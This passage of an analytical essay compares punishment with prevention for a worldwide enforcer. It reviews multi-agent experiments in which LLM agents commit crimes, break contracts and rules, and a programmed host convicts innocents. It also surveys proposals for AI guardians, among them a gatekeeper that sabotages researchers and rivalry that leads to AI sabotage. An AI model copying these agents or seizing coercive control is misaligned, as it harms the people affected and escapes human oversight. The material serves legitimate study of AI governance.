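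Commitment can also be too rigid. Leshem's *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers offenders who move first, so the enforcer sees what they have done before deciding how to respond. If a factory is visibly pouring waste into a river, a singleton should not wait for a random draw to send an inspector. It can keep the published inspection rate as a minimum and add inspections wherever it has evidence of a violation.

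Inspection, like any threat of punishment, does not deter someone whose gain from a violation exceeds the sanction, even if the rate of inspection is perfectly credible. The singleton can stop her only if the inspector arrives before she finishes.

### The mixture the models favour

In these models, the choice between punishment and prevention depends on the rule. A singleton would prevent the most dangerous violations, because a few undeterred people could do enough harm to justify a large cost per person. It would first restrict the rarest ingredients, and watch everyone only if that left too many violators. It would also punish attempts, so that people who can be deterred do not keep testing its defences.

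For acts that do limited harm and that most people would give up to avoid a moderate fine, the cheapest method is to inspect at random, with a probability slightly above b/s, and to publish the rate. For careless behaviour whose danger the singleton can't judge beforehand, it makes more sense to wait for harm and charge those who cause it. Shavell's account of fire safety combines two of these methods. Regulators require sprinklers, which are easy to check, while the threat of being sued gives owners a reason to clear away oily rags that no regulator would know about.

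A model of war also supports mixing prevention and punishment when an enforcer has resources to spare. In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) asks how a state should divide its forces between defeating an attack (denial) and hurting the attacker (punishment). Small defensive forces achieve almost nothing against a strong opponent, so a weak state should rely entirely on punishment. A state of middling strength should put all its forces into denial. Once a strong state has enough defensive forces to be very likely to win, adding more helps little, so it should put the rest into punishment. A singleton is strong by definition. However, Nakao models a single attacker who weighs gains against losses, not thousands of people with nothing to lose.

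Several discoveries would change the mixture. If only one person in a billion would attempt mass murder, and each could kill hundreds at most, watching everyone would no longer be justified, and restrictions and random inspections would be enough. If someone found a way to make a city-destroying weapon from household materials, restrictions would fail, and the singleton would have to either watch everyone or accept the losses. If subjects stopped believing the published rate of inspection, the singleton would have to carry out inspections with far fewer resources or replace them with physical barriers.

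The risk of abuse is a reason for less surveillance, but in the inspection game, inspecting less often requires a harsher sanction to deter violations. If a violation gains the violator 10, a singleton can deter it by inspecting slightly more than half the time with a sanction of 20, or slightly more than 5 per cent of the time with a sanction of 200. The second policy gives the singleton far less information to misuse, but anyone punished by mistake loses ten times as much.

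## Experiments with punishment and prevention among AI agents

A singleton would govern AI agents as well as people. Economists and criminologists developed their theories of deterrence for humans, who dislike prison and remember punishment. A language-model agent acts on its instructions, which may give it no reason to avoid a fine. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out two further difficulties. When several agents break a rule together, it is hard to tell which is responsible. And because developers can copy or modify an agent, it may be unclear which version to sanction.

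Researchers have begun to test punishment and prevention on groups of AI agents in simulated towns, markets and games.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compares punishment and prevention most directly. The researchers rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which all ten agents running the Grok language model had died within four days. They used Grok again because its town had been the most violent. In the new version, ten Grok agents with different profiles take one turn every simulated hour, choosing among 39 actions such as talking, working and voting. Four of the actions are crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. The researchers ran the new town 79 times in four studies and registered their hypotheses before each study.

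In the first study, a signed record of every action did not clearly reduce crime when nobody acted on it. Agents averaged 12.3 crimes per run without the record and 8.7 with it, but single runs ranged from 0 to 33. Iklé had similarly argued that detecting an arms control violation achieves little if no one responds to it.

The second study compared four arrangements, with five runs of three simulated days each. In one, crimes had no legal consequences. In two others, a victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. One of these based each report's chance of success on police figures from New South Wales, which ranged from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for intimidation. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. The fourth arrangement used prevention, with software blocking all four crimes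 before they took effect.

| Arrangement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, realistic chance of proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The towns with punishment had more crime than the towns without it, but they punished hardly anyone because few victims walked to the police station. Only about 6 per cent of crimes led to a proven report in the first punishment arrangement, and 4 per cent in the second.

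An agent called Anchor committed most of the crimes. It had the instruction "manufacture productive conflict" in its profile, and in its written reasoning it treated a report to the police as more conflict rather than as a drawback. Among the other nine agents, the number of crimes fell from 39 to 18 and then to 9 as proof became more certain, as deterrence theory predicts, but these numbers are too small to rule out chance.

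The zero in the last row follows from the design, since an action the software refuses can't take effect. The 37 attempts it refused, 36 of them by Anchor, are more informative. Across all four studies, the software refused 341 attempts in 18 runs. Repeated failure did not discourage Anchor, so prevention worked here with little deterrence by denial. A singleton would have to block every attempt by subjects like Anchor.

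### Better proof and the same offender

In the third study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and they reported about a third of all crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues again compared the two kinds of punishment, this time over five pairs of two-day runs. The signed record raised the share of successful reports from 42 to 92 per cent. Agents committed 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it, and they committed fewer with it in four of the five pairs.

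Anchor's crimes fell from 126 to 107, which accounts for just over half of that difference. The other agents' crimes fell from 28 to 11, a much larger drop in proportion. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions but kept committing crimes. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within an hour. The sanctions left Anchor free to act, whereas a prison would have restrained it as well as punished it. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them, a danger that prevention avoids because it doesn't depend on reports.

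This punishment never met Becker's condition that the expected sanction must exceed the gain. An agent gained 80 points of Influence, a score that determined its pay, from intimidation, the most common crime, and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Since agents reported only a third of crimes, the expected sanction was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 without it. Even if every report had been proven, agents would have had to report more than 38 per cent of crimes for the expected sanction to exceed the gain from intimidation.

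The study therefore doesn't show that an adequate punishment would fail. But a heavier fine might not have stopped Anchor. When the researchers removed the practical effects of Influence in the second study, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. Anchor seems to have followed its profile whatever the payoffs were, which makes it a mild example of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Punishment would probably work better in a town where many agents each committed a few crimes for gain.

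The researchers also told the agents how likely a crime was to be proved, so the effect of better proof can't be separated from the effect of announcing it. This matters little for a singleton, which would announce its enforcement anyway. The variation between runs is a bigger problem. In the second study, the five runs with the signed record had between 2 and 123 crimes under identical rules. Every town in the third study had punishment, so the study can't show how much punishment reduced crime.

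The software prevented only the four listed crimes, so agents could still insult or mislead each other. The researchers didn't count those harms or measure what honest agents lose when software restricts them. In some runs of the first study, the software allowed a small quota of each crime. In one of these runs, the agents used up their quota of intimidation and turned to punching.

The researchers also had a stake in the result, because two of them designed the signed record and all three designed the software that refuses crimes. They published every run, along with their data and code.

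### When the enforcer cheated

In the fourth study, the researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations and made one organisation the enforcer. That organisation, which consisted of Anchor and three other agents, hosted the system that refused crimes and judged reports. In five runs with an honest host, no agent committed a crime.

In five more runs, the researchers programmed the host to favour its own side. Anchor then committed 71 crimes, 32 against agents of the other two organisations and 39 against its own. Agents filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none. It upheld all 55 false accusations that its own side made, and each led to a sanction on an innocent agent. A singleton would have the same position as the host, but over a whole world.

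The same cheating failed when each organisation checked every action for itself and an action took effect only if the other two accepted it. Five runs produced no crimes and no false convictions, as the researchers had expected from the design. They tested one dishonest organisation out of three, so the results don't show what happens when most are dishonest.

The researchers predicted that victims would stop complaining to a host that ignored them, or would strike back. Instead, agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and no agent proposed expelling anyone from the cheating organisation. Agents like these would do little to correct a corrupt enforcer.

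### Guaranteed exchange, courts and fines

A simulated market gives a more detailed picture of which kinds of punishment fail. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, used 18 agents running the DeepSeek-V3 model. Each agent produced one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. A trader could also cheat by accepting a partner's goods and delivering nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 traders that always cheated. They ran the market once under each of eight arrangements and measured how much the average honest trader gained:

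| Arrangement | Total gain |
|---|---|
| A mediator guarantees the exchange if both traders use it | 1,556 |
| Traders can drop partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| A regulator imposes automatic, escalating penalties | 1,288 |
| Traders can only talk to each other | 1,209 |
| Traders can sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Everyone sees each trader's reputation score | 1,105 |
| Victims can pay a fee to take a cheat to court | 852 |
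| Traders can pay to punish each other | 685 |

The mediator is a form of prevention, because neither trader can cheat once both have handed it the exchange. Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment, but the table supports a narrower conclusion that punishment does badly when it depends on volunteers. A victim had to pay 1 unit to file a complaint and risked a fine of 2 if the court rejected it. Traders also had to pay to punish a cheat, while everyone else shared the benefit, so each had a reason to leave the punishing to others.

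The automatic regulator monitored every trader without needing volunteers. It gave repeat offenders a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 units, and then a three-round suspension. Honest traders gained about 7 per cent more under it than with no enforcement, and it also spread the gains most evenly. Each arrangement was run only once, so the 7 per cent gap could easily be chance. A singleton that relied on punishment would resemble this regulator much more than the court.

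In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested simpler versions of several of these arrangements on six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players who cooperate get 2 units each, and two who defect get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 extra unit whatever the other does. When the games included none of these arrangements, the models defected almost all the time and achieved only 7 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation.

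Contracts raised that figure to 80 per cent, and a mediator raised it to about 70. The figure was 59 per cent in repeated games with the same partner, where a player can punish defection by defecting later. With reputation and changing partners, it was 23 to 32 per cent, depending on how much history the players saw.

The success of contracts is good evidence for small, certain sanctions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 2 units leaves defection possible but removes the temptation, because the payment is larger than the extra unit gained by defecting. Cooperation in repeated games also rose a lot, to 99 per cent of its maximum, once Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population whose users switch to whichever models earn most. Punishment by withdrawing cooperation can therefore work well when the less successful players drop out.

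Contracts did worse than no enforcement in Ng and Shen's market, mainly because traders avoided them. Traders refused many contracts or let them expire, broke 21 per cent of those that came due, and completed less than a quarter as many trades as those who could only talk. A singleton's rules would bind its subjects without their agreement, so CoopEval's result may be the better guide to how a guaranteed sanction works once it applies.

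### Public-goods games

In a public-goods game, each player receives tokens and can keep them or put them into a common pot. The pot grows, and everyone shares it equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping everything. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less. If they can pay to punish each other, they contribute much more.

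Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a well-known version of the game with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 language model. The option to punish had raised people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At three of the six sizes, agents who contributed more tended to receive more punishment. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead. Teo warns that this targeting pattern was unstable and needs replication.

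*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with human data and likewise found that costly punishment "inverts the institution it models". The only two models whose contributions did not change at all were the two that never paid to punish anyone.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose in every round between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. In a similar earlier experiment, people moved to the group with sanctions and contributed an average of 18.3 of their 20 tokens. Agents running Llama 3.3 contributed about as much, 18.7 tokens, with little punishment. They punished roughly once for every 17 rewards, whereas people punished more than they rewarded.

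Several models that reason step by step before answering behaved very differently. OpenAI's o1-mini chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average. These free-riders could avoid sanctions by choosing the other group, an option a singleton's subjects would not have, so the results don't show whether sanctions would have deterred the models from free-riding.

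All these games leave punishment to the players, who may punish the wrong players or nobody. The results are therefore better evidence of whether AI agents make good enforcers than of how they respond to a reliable enforcer. A singleton that delegated enforcement to AI agents would need to check whom they punished.

Punishment sustained cooperation in at least one experiment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents that learned from rewards based on how well their whole group did. Without punishment, their contributions rose to 81 per cent of their tokens during training and then fell to 31 per cent. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout.

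### Where penalties changed behaviour

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, found that legal consequences strongly deterred simulated people from crime. They gave language models profiles of 10,000 imaginary people, with details such as age, income and education, and asked what each person would do when given a chance to commit a crime, such as stealing from a luxury shop. They described the legal consequences at six levels, from none to extremely severe. Crime fell as the consequences became more severe, and from the fourth level upwards nobody chose to commit a crime.

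This is weaker evidence about AI subjects than it looks, because the models were predicting what people would do. Each imaginary person also made only one choice, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would offend again after a sanction. The levels varied severity and certainty together, so either could have produced the result. At the lowest level, people "rarely get in trouble", while the fourth made serious consequences "likely".

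Wang and colleagues also simulated a company and its three workers over four months. The company aimed to maximise profit, and as new laws penalised one way of exploiting the workers, it turned to others that the law did not yet cover. The simulated town's agents similarly switched from intimidation to punching, so incomplete rules weaken punishment as well as prevention.

In another version, a corrupt legal system had a 70 per cent chance of reversing any decision in the workers' favour. The workers then filed about half as many lawsuits, and the company filed about five times as many. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected this reaction from their Grok agents but did not see it, so AI subjects may differ a good deal in how they respond to an unfair enforcer.

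Other experiments tested agents acting for themselves or for a business. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) had agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out. The agents broke their agreements in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. When the prompt told them not to, or described institutional incentives against it, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but they earned considerably less. *Institutional AI* (2026) simulated a market where firms decide how much to sell, and found that enforcement during trading reduced collusion compared with either no rules or a ban that appeared only in the agents' prompts. Ng and Shen based their automatic regulator on this system.

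Penalties can also work on programs that learn by trial and error. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which such programs set prices and learned to collude. Subtracting a penalty from the score that the programs learned from sharply reduced collusion, and a large penalty nearly eliminated it. Anchor, by contrast, kept the same profile however many sanctions it received. A singleton might therefore control some AI subjects by feeding sanctions into their training, but this would be closer to changing their goals than to deterring them.

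Stating a penalty can backfire. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants for a company. An environmental rule applied to large purchases, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. They found that specifying a penalty could turn a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favoured breaking the rule. The parents who faced fines in the Israeli day-care study may have reasoned the same way. If AI subjects would obey a rule with no stated penalty, a singleton might do better to announce none than to announce one that is less burdensome than obeying.

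## Proposals for worldwide enforcement, from 1946 to AI guardians

Experiments with a few dozen AI agents give only limited evidence of how punishment or prevention would work worldwide. Since 1946, several people have proposed ways for an authority to stop everyone on Earth from doing one dangerous thing. The earliest plans dealt with the atomic bomb and relied on human enforcers.

### Owning the dangerous activities

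In January 1946 the US government needed a position for talks at the United Nations on controlling atomic energy. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, turned to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal. The consultants concluded unanimously that the obvious scheme would not work. Under that scheme, every nation would promise not to build bombs, and international inspectors would check that it kept its word.

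Their main reason was political. As long as nations ran their own dangerous atomic plants, rivalry and fear would put more pressure on the system than any inspectors could handle. The technical problem made this worse, because most of the steps toward atomic power and toward bombs are nearly the same: mining uranium, refining it and turning it into material that can sustain a chain reaction. An inspector who finds a working plant therefore learns little about what its owners intend.

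Inspection would also take a huge staff. One type of uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want such a dreary job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would fail to recognise a plant built on a new principle. Constant questioning of each nation's honesty would create suspicion, which is a reason to start a secret bomb programme.

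The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and production plants, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run certain reactors under licence. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever they wanted it for. They wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal."

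This approach prevents violations by controlling the means of committing them. In the running example, a singleton that can't tell whether a metal part is for a pump or a weapon could make all such parts itself and treat any other workshop that makes them as a violator. Honest pump makers would then lose their trade. The consultants limited such losses by leaving as much as they safely could in national and private hands.

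The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so an authority that controlled uranium could control who made bombs. The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Bostrom imagines a world of that kind, where anyone can make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

### What happens when the alarm sounds

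The Authority could not have stopped a determined nation by force. It would have had little more than a token guard, so a government could have seized any plant on its own territory. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that a seizure would not give one nation a lead. They also wanted to lease only "denatured" fuel, mixed with something that made it hard to use in a bomb. They estimated that a nation that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

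The plan therefore offered mostly delay and a clear warning, which would give other nations time to act, but it did not specify what they should do. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the consultants deliberately kept silent about enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. In private they expected war. One imagined a dictator who seized a plant and needed about a year to make a bomb, during which the other nations would attack with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first.

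Some of the technical assumptions turned out badly. Prospectors later found uranium in unexpected places, and 25 years later nobody had shown that denaturing worked in practice. The consultants wanted the Authority to do research partly because they foresaw that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move.

### Baruch's sure punishment

The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, kept the idea of international ownership but thought a warning without penalties was worth little. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. It listed five offences: having or using an atomic bomb, having or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Baruch also suggested holding individuals responsible,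 as the Allies were then doing at the Nuremberg trials.

Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove the veto only for violations involving atomic weapons, mainly because there would be no time for argument. A nation starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an atomic plant might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

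That is a better argument for quick interception than for punishment, but Baruch did not separate the two, and spoke of "preventive action or punishment" as if either would do. Four of his five offences can happen before the offender has a bomb, so an army that punished them promptly by occupying the plant would also prevent the bomb. The difference between punishment and prevention matters for the remaining offence, because a nation that already has bombs can threaten to use them on anyone who comes to punish it.

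By contrast, Admiral William Leahy advised in a document published by the U.S. Department of State that fear of punishment was the only promising way to make people want to comply with a treaty. He wanted a majority of the Security Council to be able to impose automatic and certain penalties.

Acheson thought this was an illusion. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a three-hour talk in November 1946 in which Acheson said that no sanction is ever automatic. No world marshal existed to enforce the law. Americans had the Soviet Union in mind as the violator, and if it broke the treaty, the world would split into two blocs of roughly equal power. Punishment would then mean war. Acheson called the talk of enforcement "paper talk". He wanted some system of enforcement but warned against relying on it too heavily.

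He contrasted atomic energy with the opium trade. States can punish opium smugglers, who are individuals, but with atomic energy the violators would be states, which could hardly police themselves. He was just as doubtful about ordinary inspection. By the time an inspector could tell that a plant was making bombs, the last steps would go too fast for anyone to stop them. He preferred plants with staff from many countries, who would notice a diversion in the course of their normal work.

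Each side had found a real weakness in the other's plan. The consultants had no answer to a nation that ignored the alarm and dared the others to fight, and Baruch had nobody strong enough to carry out his punishments safely. A singleton would solve Baruch's problem because it would be the enforcer that Acheson could not find. It would still face the consultants' problem of telling peaceful work from preparation for an attack, unless its surveillance also revealed people's plans.

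### Why the plan failed

The Soviet Union answered Baruch within days. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed simply banning atomic weapons. Each state would have punished violations on its own territory, which Acheson thought states would not do.

The two governments also disagreed about the order of steps. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States wanted agreement on control before it cut its arsenal, while the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiations. Neither side changed its position in six months. The Soviet Union, unwilling to give up its veto, abstained when the UN commission voted on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

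Dropping the penalties would probably not have saved Baruch's plan. Critics have blamed its failure on his insistence on punishment without a veto, which certainly gave the Soviets an easy reason to refuse, but the Soviets also objected to international ownership and foreign inspectors. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet documents showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable.

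Nobody tried either punishment or prevention, so the failure is weak evidence about which would have worked better. It does illustrate how hard it is to create a worldwide enforcer by agreement. The strongest state has to give up its advantage and the others have to submit to controls, and whichever side goes first is exposed if the other backs out.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Later writers have imagined giving the job of worldwide enforcement to an AI. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI that would keep dangerous technology in check for a limited time. He thought destruction was becoming cheaper and easier, and asked what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people could do if they joined forces with terrorists. He also wanted to delay the Singularity, the point at which AI far beyond human intelligence transforms the world unpredictably,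 until people had worked out how to make it go well.

The Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would receive information from online and offline surveillance systems worldwide, and would control a large force of robots as well as cars, factories and buildings. Its programmed goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, and reducing disease and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, quickly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance.

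Goertzel's Nanny stops people while they are still developing a dangerous technology, and he does not mention penalties. When critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a project to build something cleverer than itself, he compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison is much less reassuring if the people being supervised have AI systems nearly as clever as the Nanny.

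The Nanny's goals could also conflict. Suppose most people want a new medical technology that the Nanny expects someone to use to create a plague. One goal would require it to block the technology, while an inhibition would require it to respect the majority, and Goertzel does not say which should take priority. He asks that the Nanny be open to the possibility that it has misunderstood its goals, though he admits it might misunderstand that instruction too.

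The Nanny must hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. Until then, it has to stop rival AIs from becoming powerful enough to threaten it. Its successor's designers would have to work under its supervision and convince it that their machine was its intended replacement, not a rival.

Besides a fixed date for ending the Nanny's rule, LessWrong's *Nanny AI* lists ending it when certain conditions are met, or never ending it. Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers both a delay and a permanent block. A condition such as "when people know how to build a safe superintelligence" fits the purpose better than a date, but somebody, probably the Nanny, would have to judge when it has been met.

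According to LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a safe superintelligence. If so, the Nanny would gain little time, because a safe superintelligence would be nearly ready when the Nanny was switched on. Goertzel replies that it is far easier to keep goals stable in a machine that hardly changes than in one that keeps redesigning itself. That removes one difficulty, but the goals could still be wrong to begin with, and a machine with an army of robots could do enormous harm without becoming any more intelligent.

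### The Sysop and Tegmark's guardians

Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a more complete form of prevention about ten years before Goertzel's proposal. His Sysop, named after the system operator who runs a computer network, was a friendly superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. People could ask it for almost anything, and it would refuse requests that violated someone else's rights. He presented this as speculation about what such an AI might do, and he set no end date for the Sysop's role.

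The Sysop would watch everything, but it would hardly need to predict anyone's behaviour. If it controlled the matter in a knife, it could let people carry knives anywhere and stop the blade from cutting anyone who had not consented. The weapon builder could finish her device and press the button, and nothing would happen. Enforcers raise false alarms largely because they have to act early, but the Sysop could wait until the last instant. No human police force could do this, and it would require far more power over the physical world than any other proposal here.

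The physicist Max Tegmark described several AI guardians in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which sets out a range of possible futures with superintelligence. Three of them keep order in quite different ways:

- The **benevolent dictator** runs society openly. It forbids harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and enforces strict rules through close surveillance and punishment. Most people are content with it.
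- The **gatekeeper** has the single aim of preventing another superintelligence, and interferes as little as it can. It first tries to discourage researchers, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it. Technological progress stays limited for good.
- The **protector god** looks after human happiness while letting people feel in control of their own lives. It hides so well that many doubt it exists.

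The gatekeeper is close to Bostrom's subtle enforcer, and would deter hardly anyone for the same reason. If it edits researchers' memories, it does to a handful of people what critics of the God Machine feared. The protector god can't punish anyone without revealing itself, unless people mistake its punishments for bad luck, and then they wouldn't learn which rule they had broken. Of the three, only the dictator can use threats, because its subjects know that it exists and what it forbids.

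Two well-known stories show the extremes of punishment and prevention. In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor called Klaatu explains that other planets have created robots to keep the peace. The robots act automatically against anyone at the first sign of aggression, the penalty is too terrible to risk, and nobody can revoke their power. The planets live without armies and are otherwise free. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor who has seen a devastating war builds robots to serve people and guard them from harm. They take away tools, cars and anything else that might hurt someone, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. The inventor can't switch them off. Williamson's robots fail chiefly because "harm" has no limit. A preventive machine with a rule as narrow as that of Klaatu's robots, which covers only aggression, would be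 much less frightening.

### Sabotage between rivals

All these guardians would operate in a world where one agency has already won. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how rival states might stop anyone from winning. They expect that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger everybody. Either way, its rivals have a reason to wreck the project first, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

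*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers are already in a standoff in which each deters the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that states tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

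Hendrycks and colleagues call the sabotage "preventive", but write that a bid for dominance would "invite a debilitating response", which sounds like retaliation. Sabotage that destroys a project before it succeeds is prevention. The threat of such sabotage is deterrence by denial, because a government that expects to lose its data centres has little reason to try for dominance. The sabotage would be punishment only if the rivals did more damage than was needed to stop the project.

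The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A country can still launch missiles from its submarines after a nuclear attack, but it may have no way to hit back once a rival has gained a decisive superintelligence. It therefore has to act on a warning, which requires being able to detect the development that would trigger its response.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in August 2025 that it often couldn't. Satellites can find a large data centre, but not a better algorithm that lets a smaller one do the same work. A state might miss the decisive step, or attack a harmless project because it misread the signs. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in September 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that the step to watch for is an attempt to hand AI research over to AIs that improve each other without human involvement. In their view, such a project would be hard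 to hide from a determined intelligence service, because it would need a lot of computing power and many people would know about it.

The reply makes the trigger more definite, but spies would still have to judge how much of a company's research its AIs were doing, and that share can rise gradually. A false alarm would also be far worse than in Bostrom's Panopticon, where an officer first asks for an explanation, because it could start a war between nuclear powers. Letting rivals look inside data centres would reduce the chance of a mistake, but it would also show them where to strike.

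Terrorists may have no data centre to lose, so for them Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping the means of attack out of reach by tracking AI chips and guarding the files that contain advanced models. They compare chips with uranium, which the 1946 proposals would have put under international control.

### A treaty that may stop but not punish

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its members would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, restrict some kinds of research, and track advanced chips. A training run over the limit would be illegal whatever its purpose, as uranium mining would have been under the Acheson–Lilienthal report, so inspectors would not have to work out its owners' intentions.

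Article XII allows members to use force against a project that threatens to create superintelligence. They may sabotage it, seize its chips or destroy its equipment, but only to stop it, and they have to end the use of force once the danger has passed. The article does not permit force as a punishment.

Baruch would have found this too weak, since a government caught cheating could lose its data centre and otherwise be no worse off than before. Iklé's complaint about responses that let a cheat risk nothing applies here too, although a large data centre is expensive to lose. But the restriction is useful because it gives a state a reason to shut down its project if attacked, whereas a state that expects punishment anyway may race to finish. The restriction also makes it harder for members to use the treaty as an excuse for a war they wanted for other reasons.

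Chips are a less reliable bottleneck than uranium. Every large economy uses them for harmless purposes, and better algorithms reduce the number that a dangerous project needs, so the treaty's limits would have to tighten over time. A stolen AI model can also be copied, unlike stolen uranium. But very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors have far fewer places to start.

### Promising not to attack

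Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for a way to make sabotage unnecessary. If the United States seemed likely to develop AI powerful enough to overwhelm any other country, rivals who feared for their survival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States could reduce that danger by convincing them that it would never "trample" them, Patell and Guest's term for using AI to threaten their existence.

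An enforcer that relies on punishment has to convince people that it will carry out its threats, whereas a state that could become a singleton has to convince others that it won't hurt them, even when it could gain a great deal by doing so.

The state could ensure that it would lose something by breaking the promise, for instance by making the promise in public and staking its reputation on it. Patell and Guest see two problems with this. Losses that look large today might be trivial beside the gains from dominating the world, and other states can punish a broken promise only if they still have the power to do so. The state's intentions might also change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. The alternative is to apply prevention to the enforcer itself through what they call a foreclosure guarantee, an action after which trampling becomes very difficult or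 impossible.

One option they list is to write other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. A model that followed such a specification would refuse to help its own government endanger another state's survival, so the AI would enforce the promise. Rivals would need to know that the model had learned the rule and that nobody was keeping a second model without it. Forethought's proposal, also from 2026, gives AI a larger role by putting a superintelligent nightwatchman aboard every probe that leaves the solar system.

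Patell and Guest accept that no promise is likely to reassure rivals who are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it against them. But real governments are less certain, and may also expect to catch up eventually, so a modest and temporary reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic. Patell and Guest quote them as writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them".

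### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who enforces | What triggers action | Punishes or prevents | What ends its powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | An international authority, with nations responding to its warnings | Any unauthorised mining or production, or the seizure of a plant | Prevents | No date; the United Nations oversees it |
| Baruch Plan | The same authority, with UN penalties that no state can veto | Five listed offences | Both | No date |
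| AI Nanny | A mildly superhuman AI with robots | Development of a dangerous technology | Prevents | Handover to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
| Sysop | A superintelligence that controls matter | An act that would violate someone's rights | Prevents | Nothing planned |
| Benevolent dictator | A superintelligence, openly | Any breach of its rules | Both | Nothing planned |
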